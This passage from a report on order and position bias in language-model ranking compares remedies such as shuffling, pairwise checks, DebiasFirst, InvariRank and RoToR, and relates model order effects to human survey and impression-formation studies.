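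The two studies also give opposite advice about temperature, although both methods need varied outputs. Tang and colleagues raised it from 0 to as much as 0.75 and saw little effect, because the shuffles had already produced varied outputs. A pair has only two orders, so the variation has to come from random sampling, and Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking about each pair many times at a higher temperature. Their remedy still averages over both orders, so their results count against averaging only when the model's answers are nearly deterministic.

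A second proposal is to use position bias as a signal of quality. If a model strongly favours whichever option comes first, both options may be good, and if it favours whichever comes second, both may be poor. Either result could prompt a human review. But the quality level at which the preference flips differs between models and tasks, so a user would first have to measure it on items of known quality.

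### What the alternatives cost

The table compares the remedies for a list of 20 events. Each shuffled prompt contains the whole list, so the number of descriptions the model processes is a better guide to the computation needed than the number of prompts.

| Remedy | How it deals with order | Prompts | Descriptions read | Works with commercial chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five shuffles | Averages over positions | 5 | 100 | Yes |
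| Twenty shuffles | Averages over positions | 20 | 400 | Yes |
| Every pair in both orders | Gives each event both positions | 380 | 760 | Yes |
| Rating events singly | Leaves no order to vary | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Training on shuffled lists | Teaches the model that order is irrelevant | 1 | 20 | Only if the provider allows training |
| A model built to ignore order | Blocks or standardises information about order | 1 | 20 | No |

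Asking about every pair in both orders takes the most compute of these options, and it is better at detecting order effects than at resolving them, because the user still has to decide what to do with the pairs that flip. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which covers a training method, measures accuracy with a strict version of this check, counting a judge as correct only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time by ordinary accuracy but scores 0 on this measure.

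Other comparisons can often settle ties. If the election and the bank collapse tie, the election may still beat more of the other 18 events. This is presumably part of why Pokharel and colleagues got stable rankings from large tournaments in which each pair appeared in a random order.

In Tang and colleagues' sorting tasks, a pairwise method with a budget similar to that of 20 shuffles had a tau 15 points lower on average than the shuffles did. It also scored below a single listwise run in all six comparisons, for example 73.3 against 83.5 for GPT-4 on arithmetic. The method builds its ranking from a sequence of comparisons. Testing every pair in both orders might work better, but it would take more model calls.

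Rating each item separately takes little compute and prevents a grave event at the top of the list from lowering the scores of the events below it. However, the method can produce ties, its calibration is uncertain, and its scores are fully exposed to emotive wording because the model can't compare one event's description with another's.

Calibration is less of a problem for models trained on the task. In *Make Large Language Model a Better Ranker*, Chao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared their own listwise system with TALLRec, which judges items one at a time. On lists of films, books, games and music, the two systems' nDCG@10 scores never differed by more than 0.02. But both systems had learned from users' star ratings, whereas a general-purpose chatbot that rates news events has had no similar training on a common scale of importance.

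### Training on shuffled lists

A developer can show the model the same items in many orders during training, always with the same correct ranking. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. In ordinary search data, relevant passages tend to be near the top, so a model can learn to favour early positions. Random shuffling weakens this pattern, but by chance some passages still appear more often in some parts of the list.

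DebiasFirst instead shuffles the list once, cuts it into groups and rotates the groups, so that each passage appears in every part of the list. It also reweights the training examples. The researchers first measured how often an existing ranker moves a passage from each input position to each output position, then gave common moves less weight in training and rare ones more.

The table gives nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, averaged over ten search collections.

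| Training | Search engine's order | Shuffled order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Balanced positions | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

Random shuffling removed most of the drop, and balanced positions removed all of it. These are averages over many queries, so the ranking of any one list may still have changed. When the relevant passage was among the first three, DebiasFirst did slightly worse than RankZephyr, a ranker trained with random shuffling, because it no longer had a bias that helped in those cases.

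Qiao and colleagues then added permutation self-consistency to DebiasFirst and to First, a similar ranker without their corrections. DebiasFirst gained less from it than First did, and peaked after 4 shuffles on one set of queries and 6 on the other, compared with 6 and 8 for First. A single DebiasFirst ranking beat First's combined ranking in all 20 runs on one set of queries and in 17 of 20 on the other. Qiao and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias in training works better than correcting it afterwards. But DebiasFirst also ranked lists better in their original order, so its lead doesn't come entirely from handling order better.

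Chao and colleagues penalise order sensitivity during training. Their system ranks each list in its original order and in a shuffled one, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two sets of output probabilities. On films, the system had an nDCG@10 of 0.693 and took 0.25 seconds per list, compared with 0.703 and 1.38 seconds for averaging over five orders without the penalty. They warn that this training makes the model worse at tasks other than recommendation.

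All these methods need correctly ranked lists to train on. For search, a developer can take the labels from GPT-4, as Qiao and colleagues did. Another model could label importance in the same way, but the trained model would then probably learn that model's responses to names and emotive wording along with its judgement.

### Models built to ignore order

Training reduces order sensitivity but does not rule it out. InvariRank, introduced by Bito and colleagues in *One Pass, Any Order*, removes the two ways order can affect a score.

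The first is causal attention, which lets later events use information from earlier ones. InvariRank prevents this with a mask that lets tokens in an event's description use information only from the shared instructions and earlier tokens of the same description.

The second route is the distance between tokens, which many models encode. An event at the end of the list is further from the instructions than one at the start. InvariRank removes this difference by giving every event the same position numbers. If the instructions take up positions 1 to 100, the descriptions of the dam failure, the election and the other three events all start at 101. The model therefore processes each event as if it came immediately after the instructions.

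Each event's score then depends only on the instructions and that event's description. The score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the description's tokens. One pass through the model yields all the scores, and sorting them gives the ranking.

Comparison between items enters only during training. For each pair in which item i should rank above item j, the system adds a penalty of

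|ΔnDCG_ij| × log(1 + exp(−σ(s_i − s_j))),

where s_i and s_j are the two scores, σ is a constant, and ΔnDCG_ij is how much swapping the two items would change the quality of the ranking. The penalty is large when the model scores the wrong item higher and the mistake affects the top of the list.

The next table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. The method in the third row builds the ranking greedily over many prompts. Ordinary training uses the same penalty as InvariRank but leaves attention and positions unchanged.

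| Method | Films: nDCG@10 | Films: tau across orders | Books: nDCG@10 | Books: tau across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.238 | 0.536 | 0.154 | 0.598 |
| Averaging over orders | 0.245 | 0.689 | 0.167 | 0.728 |
| Greedy selection | 0.246 | 0.771 | 0.152 | 0.808 |
| Ordinary training | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.411 | 0.776 |
| InvariRank | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.387 | 0.983 |

InvariRank's tau is close to 1 on both datasets. It presumably falls short of 1 because rounding can swap items with nearly equal scores. Most of the stability comes from the mask. With the mask alone, tau on the film lists was 0.919, and with shared positions alone it was 0.539, about the same as with no training.

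Compared with ordinary training, this approach lowers nDCG@10 by 0.032 on films and 0.024 on books. With Mistral 7B, the losses were 0.018 on films and 0.046 on books. Bito and colleagues attribute the losses to the missing comparisons between items, which can carry useful information.

Those comparisons could matter more for ranking by importance than for ranking films. A model that reads each item in isolation can't detect that two of the aid requests come from the same household, or that one news item reports the cause of another. It also can't judge that ten deaths are many on a quiet day and few during a war, unless the instructions describe the day. In the report's terms, InvariRank is a form of pointwise rating that processes the whole list in one pass and learns a common scale from training.

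Isolation also seems to need that training. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that isolate items without retraining the model. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions from a set of documents, only one of which was relevant. With 30 documents, the unmodified model was right 51.5 to 55.6% of the time, depending on where the relevant document was. With one isolating method, the document's position made no difference, but the model was right only 14.1% of the time. With the other, it was right about 2% of the time.

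RoToR, their own method, makes the user's order irrelevant while still letting the model use information from the other items when it processes each one. It first sorts the items by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. For the running example, that gives bank collapse, dam failure, election, extinction, vaccine approval. When the model processes an event, RoToR treats the sorted list as a circle and assigns position numbers so that this event comes last. For the dam failure, the order is election, extinction, vaccine approval, bank collapse, dam failure.

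With 30 documents, RoToR answered 59.0 to 59.5% of questions correctly wherever the relevant document appeared, which was more consistent and more accurate than the unmodified model. It did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions, at 62.8% compared with 65.5%, partly because options such as "none of the above" only make sense in their original place. Yoon and colleagues fixed this by running the model with and without RoToR and keeping the more confident answer. They tested the method on question answering, not ranking.

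The method also needs extra computation, even though it uses only one prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B with 30 documents, the extra computation was about 15 times what the unmodified model needed, not far from the amount needed to run 20 shuffles. For a larger model with shorter items, the extra was only 3%.

RoToR makes the output independent of the user's order, but it doesn't remove position bias entirely. The items are still in a fixed order when the model writes its answer, and some may benefit from their position. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points with 20 documents and 1.5 with 30. A chatbot user could get the same kind of stability by sorting every list alphabetically before pasting it into the prompt, but a model that favours early items would then always favour the bank collapse over the vaccine approval.

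## Comparison with human ranking biases

Psychologists and survey researchers found order and framing effects in people decades before language models existed, and models may share them. A model could resemble people in the direction of these effects, their size, or the conditions under which they occur. It can match people in one of these respects but not the others, and few experiments have given people and models the same items in the same orders.

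### Order and framing effects in people

The closest human counterpart to ranking news events by importance is an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey of American adults, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable for a child to have. Of the people who gave complete answers, 905 saw the list in the standard order and 446 saw it in reverse. For seven of the 13 qualities, the table gives the percentage of people who put each in their top three.

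| Quality | Place in standard list | Standard order | Reversed order | Rank, standard | Rank, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4 | 10.1 | 5 | 11 |
| Honesty | 3 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound judgement | 5 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Obedience | 9 | 30.7 | 36.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Consideration for others | 11 | 24.9 | 39.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Curiosity | 12 | 17.9 | 24.9 | 8 | 6 |
| Being a good student | 13 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 12 | 7 |

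The primacy effect was as large as 17 percentage points. If we rank the 13 qualities by their percentages in each order, the two rankings differ on 15 of the 78 pairs, a Kendall's tau of 0.62. Honesty stayed first despite losing 17 points, but good manners fell six places. Assignment to the two orders was not purely random, since the people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the effect look smaller than it was.

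Order has a smaller effect in elections, where voters often know the candidates. A 1998 study by Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick covered 118 races in Ohio, where the order of names varies between precincts. Order affected the vote in about half of the races, and the first-listed candidate usually gained, by 2.5 percentage points on average.

People do not always show primacy, so there is no single human pattern for a model to match. Krosnick and Alwin note that many survey experiments found no order effect and that some found recency. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) describes the findings as inconsistent and the conditions for each effect as poorly specified.

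In memory experiments, people who hear a list of words and then recall them in any order remember the first few and the last few best. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had people count for 30 seconds before recalling the words. This removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first, which suggests that the two advantages have different causes.

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, studied how the order of adjectives describing a person affects the impression they give. He read six adjectives to 34 people, starting with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ending with "stubborn" and "envious". Another 24 people heard the same adjectives in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose problems held back their abilities. A third group of 24 heard the list with the unfavourable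 adjectives first and then heard it in the opposite order, and 14 of them said their impression had changed.

Asch's groups were small, and he relied heavily on their written sketches. The results were less clear when he repeated the test with a list that had only one clearly doubtful trait, "evasive". For some people, hearing that word last overturned the whole impression. *Forming impressions of personality*, a record kept by the replication-tracking group FORRT, lists later replications, including one that supports a small primacy effect.

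Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that order can also affect numerical estimates. They gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct product is 40,320. People apparently worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there. Irrelevant numbers had a similar effect. When a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10, people's median estimate of the African share of United Nations members was 25%, compared with 45% when it stopped at 65.

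Framing strongly affected people's choices in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem. 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 22% when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

### Which explanations could apply to a model

Krosnick and Alwin give several reasons for order effects, and they apply to models to very different degrees.

Limited memory explains why people forget options that an interviewer reads aloud. It can't explain the survey result above, because people had the card in front of them, and it can't literally apply to a model whose prompt contains the whole list. A model can still use some parts of a long prompt better than others, as in the "lost in the middle" effect. That pattern resembles the memory curve, but the middle items are still in the prompt, and the curve's explanation in terms of short-term and long-term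 memory doesn't apply.

Another reason is satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A person who reads down the card can stop at the third quality that seems good enough, which saves effort and favours the top of the list. A model that answers directly saves no computation this way, because it processes every item before it writes the first word of its answer, and the computation is the same whichever item it picks.

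Some model behaviour nevertheless looks like satisficing. The models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. A person might do the same by accepting the first option if it is good enough and otherwise moving on. The results are similar, but people satisfice to save effort, and models have no such effort to save. Reasoning models may be an exception, because they write out intermediate steps and could stop once they have made a case for one item. A tester could check whether those steps discuss every item.

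Early items may set a standard for interpreting later ones, and of the explanations for human order effects, this one transfers best to language models. Asch thought that the first adjectives describing a person gave the impression a direction, and that people fitted the later adjectives to it. "Impulsive" sounded better after "intelligent" than after "envious". In another experiment, people gave gentler synonyms for "calm" when it followed "kind, wise, honest" than when it followed "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous".

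Causal attention allows a similar effect in a model, because early items can affect how the model represents later ones. The effect need not favour the early items, and in the experiment most like Asch's it did not.

### Direction

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's test for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He generated 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three positive and three negative adjectives, but one description listed the positive ones first and the other the negative ones. The models first chose between the two candidates in one prompt, then rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5. The table gives percentages of the 200 pairs.

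| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together: chose positive-first | 65.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Together: chose negative-first | 31 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Separately: positive-first rated higher | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Separately: negative-first rated higher | 23 | 59 | 17.5 |
| Separately: equal ratings | 67.5 | 39.5 | 77.5 |

When the models rated candidates separately, GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both the same score. When the scores differed, all three models favoured the candidate whose negative adjectives came first, which is the reverse of Asch's result. The imbalances are too large to be chance. Hämäläinen suggests that the models give more weight to the most recent words, which were positive in the favoured candidate's description.

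The side-by-side results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o leaned in the same direction as people. Gemini's even split could mean it had no preference, but a model that always picked Candidate A would also split about evenly, because the order of the descriptions was random. Claude correctly refused to choose every time, on the grounds that the candidates were identical.

Asch's main comparison used separate groups, each of which heard one order, although Hämäläinen writes that Asch showed people both candidates at once. Hämäläinen's separate ratings are therefore the closer parallel, but the match is still loose. Asch asked for an impression, not a hiring score, and his favourable list moved gradually from good to bad, whereas Hämäläinen drew adjectives at random and counted "shrewd" and "restrained" as negative.

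Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, using questions from the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys. They altered the questions in ways known to shift people's answers, and sampled 50 answers per question from nine models. Three were base models, trained only to continue text. The other six were trained further to follow instructions or to produce answers that people prefer.

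The researchers reversed the answer options for 271 questions. For another 40, they replaced "allow" with "forbid", because people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. They also scrambled the letters inside words, which people can usually still read. In the first two columns of the table, a positive number means that answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and an asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant. The last column shows how much scrambling changed the answers to the 271 questions.

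| Model | Options reversed | "Forbid" for "allow" | Letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | +24.9 | −60.4 | −0.3* |
| Llama 2 13B, base | +45.8 | −55.1 | +11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | +5.1 | −42.2 | +3.2* |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | −9.8 | −7.1* | +12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −9.3 | −7.3* | +10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −0.5* | +4.0* | +15.0 |
| Solar 70B | −9.7 | +6.8* | +8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7* | +25.3 | +16.0 |
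| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | +8.6* | +11.9 |

When the options were reversed, the three base models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's. Four of the six further-trained models shifted in the opposite direction, and the other two showed no clear effect. Scrambling letters affected most of the further-trained models more than reversing the options did, so their answers were sensitive to changes that hardly matter to people.

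The direction of the order results is less certain than the table suggests. Tjuatja and colleagues treat a positive score as primacy, but the formula in their paper never gives a positive score to a model that always picks the first option. Such a model scores 0 if the reversed answers are relabelled to match the original order, as the text describes, and −100 if they are not. The error may be in the printed formula and not in the analysis.

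The "forbid" results have a different weakness, because some rewordings changed more than one word. One original question is whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people respond to displays. The reworded version is whether to forbid companies from using it to track employees' attendance. A model could reasonably answer that one use is acceptable and the other is not.

Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, found that primacy was the most common pattern. They tested 13 models on five labelling tasks with shuffled candidate labels and three summarisation tasks with 5, 10 or 20 shuffled news articles. In the labelling tasks, they recorded primacy when more than 40% of a model's choices came from the first third of the list. In the summarisation tasks, they applied the same threshold to the model's attention to the articles, which they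 estimated from how closely the summary resembled each one. Primacy appeared in 73 of the 104 combinations of model and task.

GPT-4 showed no position effect on any of the labelling tasks but showed primacy on all three summarising tasks. The summarising tasks are the better guide to importance because a news summary, unlike a label, has no correct answer. But the effects on those tasks were small, and the researchers chose the 40% threshold themselves. They also tested no people, so their results show only that models often have a bias that people sometimes have.

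### Size

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports order effects far larger than those in the survey about children. The researchers put questions from well-known psychology studies to an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, about 1,000 times per study at temperature 1. On nine questions, the model gave the same answer in at least 99% of runs, and they then reversed the order of the options.

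Three of the nine answers changed greatly when the order was reversed. The model described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs in the original order and as strongly liberal in 99.3% in the reversed order. When asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a helpful side effect, it answered "a lot" in over 99% of runs in one order and "none" in 96% in the other. Given a 1% chance of either a film star's kiss or $50, it chose the kiss every time when that option came first but only 54% of the time when it came second. Park and colleagues describe this last change as much larger than the order effects typically seen in people.

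Even within this one model, the direction of the order effect varied by question. The model took the last option on the politics and praise questions but favoured the first on the kiss question. On the other six questions, reversing the options changed the main answer's share by 8 percentage points or less, so the model was often less affected by order than people are.

These percentages are also misleading measures of how susceptible people and models are to order. Suppose 1,000 people choose between the election and the bank collapse. Of these, 850 have a firm view, and the other 150 are indifferent and pick whichever event comes first. Reversing the order moves the result by 15 percentage points. A model as indifferent as those 150 people would pick the first event in every run, so reversing the order would move its result by 100 points. The human figure is smaller only because it includes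 people with firm views.

Running one model a thousand times is more like asking one person the same question a thousand times than like polling a thousand people. Seen this way, Park and colleagues' result is that one respondent changed its answer substantially on three of nine questions. The closer human comparison is therefore not a survey but Asch's 24 listeners who heard both orders, 14 of whom reported a changed impression. However, they heard the lists back to back and had to comment on the difference, which may have encouraged them to find one.

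Prompting the model to answer as different people doesn't necessarily reproduce the variation in a human sample either. Park and colleagues gave it random combinations of age, race, religion and other characteristics, then asked whether it was permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The model answered no in all 982 runs, whereas 17% of people in a large replication answered yes.

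Pooled rankings allow a somewhat fairer comparison between the survey and the Zurich vote. Reversing the list gave a tau of 0.62 for people and −0.2 for LLaMA-2. The gap is large, but the lists differed in length and subject, and the people's opinions varied much more to begin with. The gap also depends on the model, since GPT-4 was steadier than LLaMA-2.

Framing effects in models can be larger or smaller than in people. In 1981, the framing of the disease problem shifted people's choices by 50 percentage points. Chandramouli and Gernand found that, without information cards, framing shifted six models' choices by 27 to 79 points on similar problems, and students' choices by about 20 points in a less controlled test.

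GPT-3.5 showed no framing effect on another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which someone buying a cheap item and an expensive one can save a fixed amount by going to a more distant shop. In the original study, 68% of people would go if the saving was on the cheap item and 29% if it was on the expensive one. In the large replication, the figures were 49% and 32%. GPT-3.5 chose to go every time in both versions. Its consistency may be more sensible, since the total saving is the same, but a small framing effect can't be detected when the model always gives the same answer.

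The replication also shows that the human benchmark depends on the study. The gap between the two versions was 39 points in the original and 17 in the replication, so a model with a gap of 25 points would look less biased than the people in the original study but more biased than those in the replication.

### Conditions

Tjuatja and colleagues cite evidence that people who feel sure of their opinions are less affected by changes to a question. They looked for the same link in models, using the spread of a model's answers as a measure of its uncertainty, and found little sign of it in seven of the nine. On the reversed questions, the two smaller base models shifted their answers further when they appeared more certain, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.78 between uncertainty and shift.

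This seems to contradict the evidence that order matters most when a model barely prefers one option. The way uncertainty is measured may explain the conflict. A model that always picks the first option gives the same answer every time it sees the options in one order, so it looks completely certain, but reversing the options changes all of its answers. To measure how sure a model is of the option itself, a tester has to average over both orders.

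Differences in respondents' ability offer a better parallel. In the survey about children, Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had at least some college education and a good vocabulary score with people who had neither. They focused on the first three and last three qualities on the card. Reversing the list significantly changed how often the second group chose each of these six qualities, but it significantly changed only one of them in the first group. This difference between the groups was partly due to their sample sizes.

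Guo and Vosoughi (2025), in the published version of their study, similarly report that more accurate models tend to show weaker position effects. But they point out that a model that is always right cannot show a position effect. This can't explain why people are more stable on a question with no right answer. Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend with model size.

According to Krosnick and Alwin, longer lists make order effects more likely in people, especially when several options seem about equally good. Models' rankings also became less stable when Bito and colleagues lengthened their lists of films and books. Anything that makes close comparisons harder would produce the same result, so this similarity is weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism.

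One condition from the human study would be easy to test on models. After people had chosen the three most desirable qualities, the interviewers asked which three were least important. Order had almost no effect on these second answers, with a significant change only for good manners. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because people knew the list by then and had fewer options left. A tester could ask a model to choose its top two events and then, in the same conversation, the least important of the others. If order affected the second answer as much as the first, familiarity with the list would not be helping the model as it seems to help people.

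### What a fair comparison needs

Studies that compare people with models should give both the same items, in the same orders, with the same question. Tjuatja and colleagues compared models with trends from earlier research, and Hämäläinen compared them with an experiment from 1946, so neither design can show whether different results come from differences between people and models or from differences between the tasks. The items should also be new, because models have probably read about the disease problem and Asch's adjectives many times and may reproduce the published results.

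Each person should rank the list twice, a few weeks apart to limit the influence of memory. Half should see the same order both times, and the other half two different orders. As in the shuffle test, the loss of agreement due to order is N − S, where N is now the average tau for the first group and S the average for the second. Because each comparison is between two rankings by the same person, differences of opinion between people can't shrink the measured loss.

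The shuffle test gives the same measure for a model. Repeating the test makes the estimate for that model more precise, but the tester has to test more models to learn whether the result holds for models in general. The tester should also report which list positions gain an advantage, since people and a model could have the same N − S while favouring opposite ends of the list.

None of the experiments described here meets all of these conditions, although Zhou and Zhang asked 20 people and four models to judge headlines about the same events.

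### Did models learn these biases from people?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned people's biases too. This is plausible for framing. Writers describe losses in more alarming language and recommend caution more often when they do, and a model that predicts text well would learn that association. It would then shift in the same direction as people when the wording changes between gains and losses, as most models do.

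The case that models inherit the bias from people is weaker for order. If someone chooses good manners because it was at the top of a card, text that records the choice rarely includes the order of the items, so a model would have little chance to learn a link between position and choice. It could instead learn the convention, common in news reports and many lists, of putting the most important thing first. Applying that convention to a list in arbitrary order would also produce primacy, but the model would be misapplying a sensible writing habit rather than inheriting a flaw in human judgement.

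The best evidence that models inherit order effects from human text comes from the base models in Tjuatja and colleagues' study. These models had learned only from text, and they shifted in the human direction when the options were reversed, whereas most of the further-trained models didn't. If the doubt about the formula is unfounded, this suggests that reading text produces a human-like order effect and later training removes or reverses it. But the same base models went strongly against the human pattern when the wording changed between "forbid" and "allow", so they weren't human-like in general.

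Other patterns are hard to trace to people. Guo and Vosoughi found that three models in the Llama 2 family favoured the middle of a list of emotions, which they say is not commonly reported in people. They suspect that this preference comes from the initial training on text, but they did not test this. GPT-4o-mini had a similar preference among résumés. The later-trained models' sensitivity to scrambled letters and the reversal of Asch's result also differ from how people respond.

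The main alternative is that order effects come from how the models process text. Causal attention can't fully explain them, though. Guo and Vosoughi also tested T5 and Flan-T5, older models in which the part that reads the prompt lets every word draw on the words before and after it. Position effects were about as common in these models as in the others, and the smaller T5 showed primacy on all eight tasks. The training text, the later training and other features of the design are also possible causes.

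An experiment could separate the effect of the training text from that of the model's design. A developer would train two copies of a small model on the same text, but shuffle the lists in one copy's data wherever their order carries no meaning. If the convention of putting important things first causes primacy, the copy trained on shuffled lists should show less of it. If both copies favour the same positions equally, something else is the cause.
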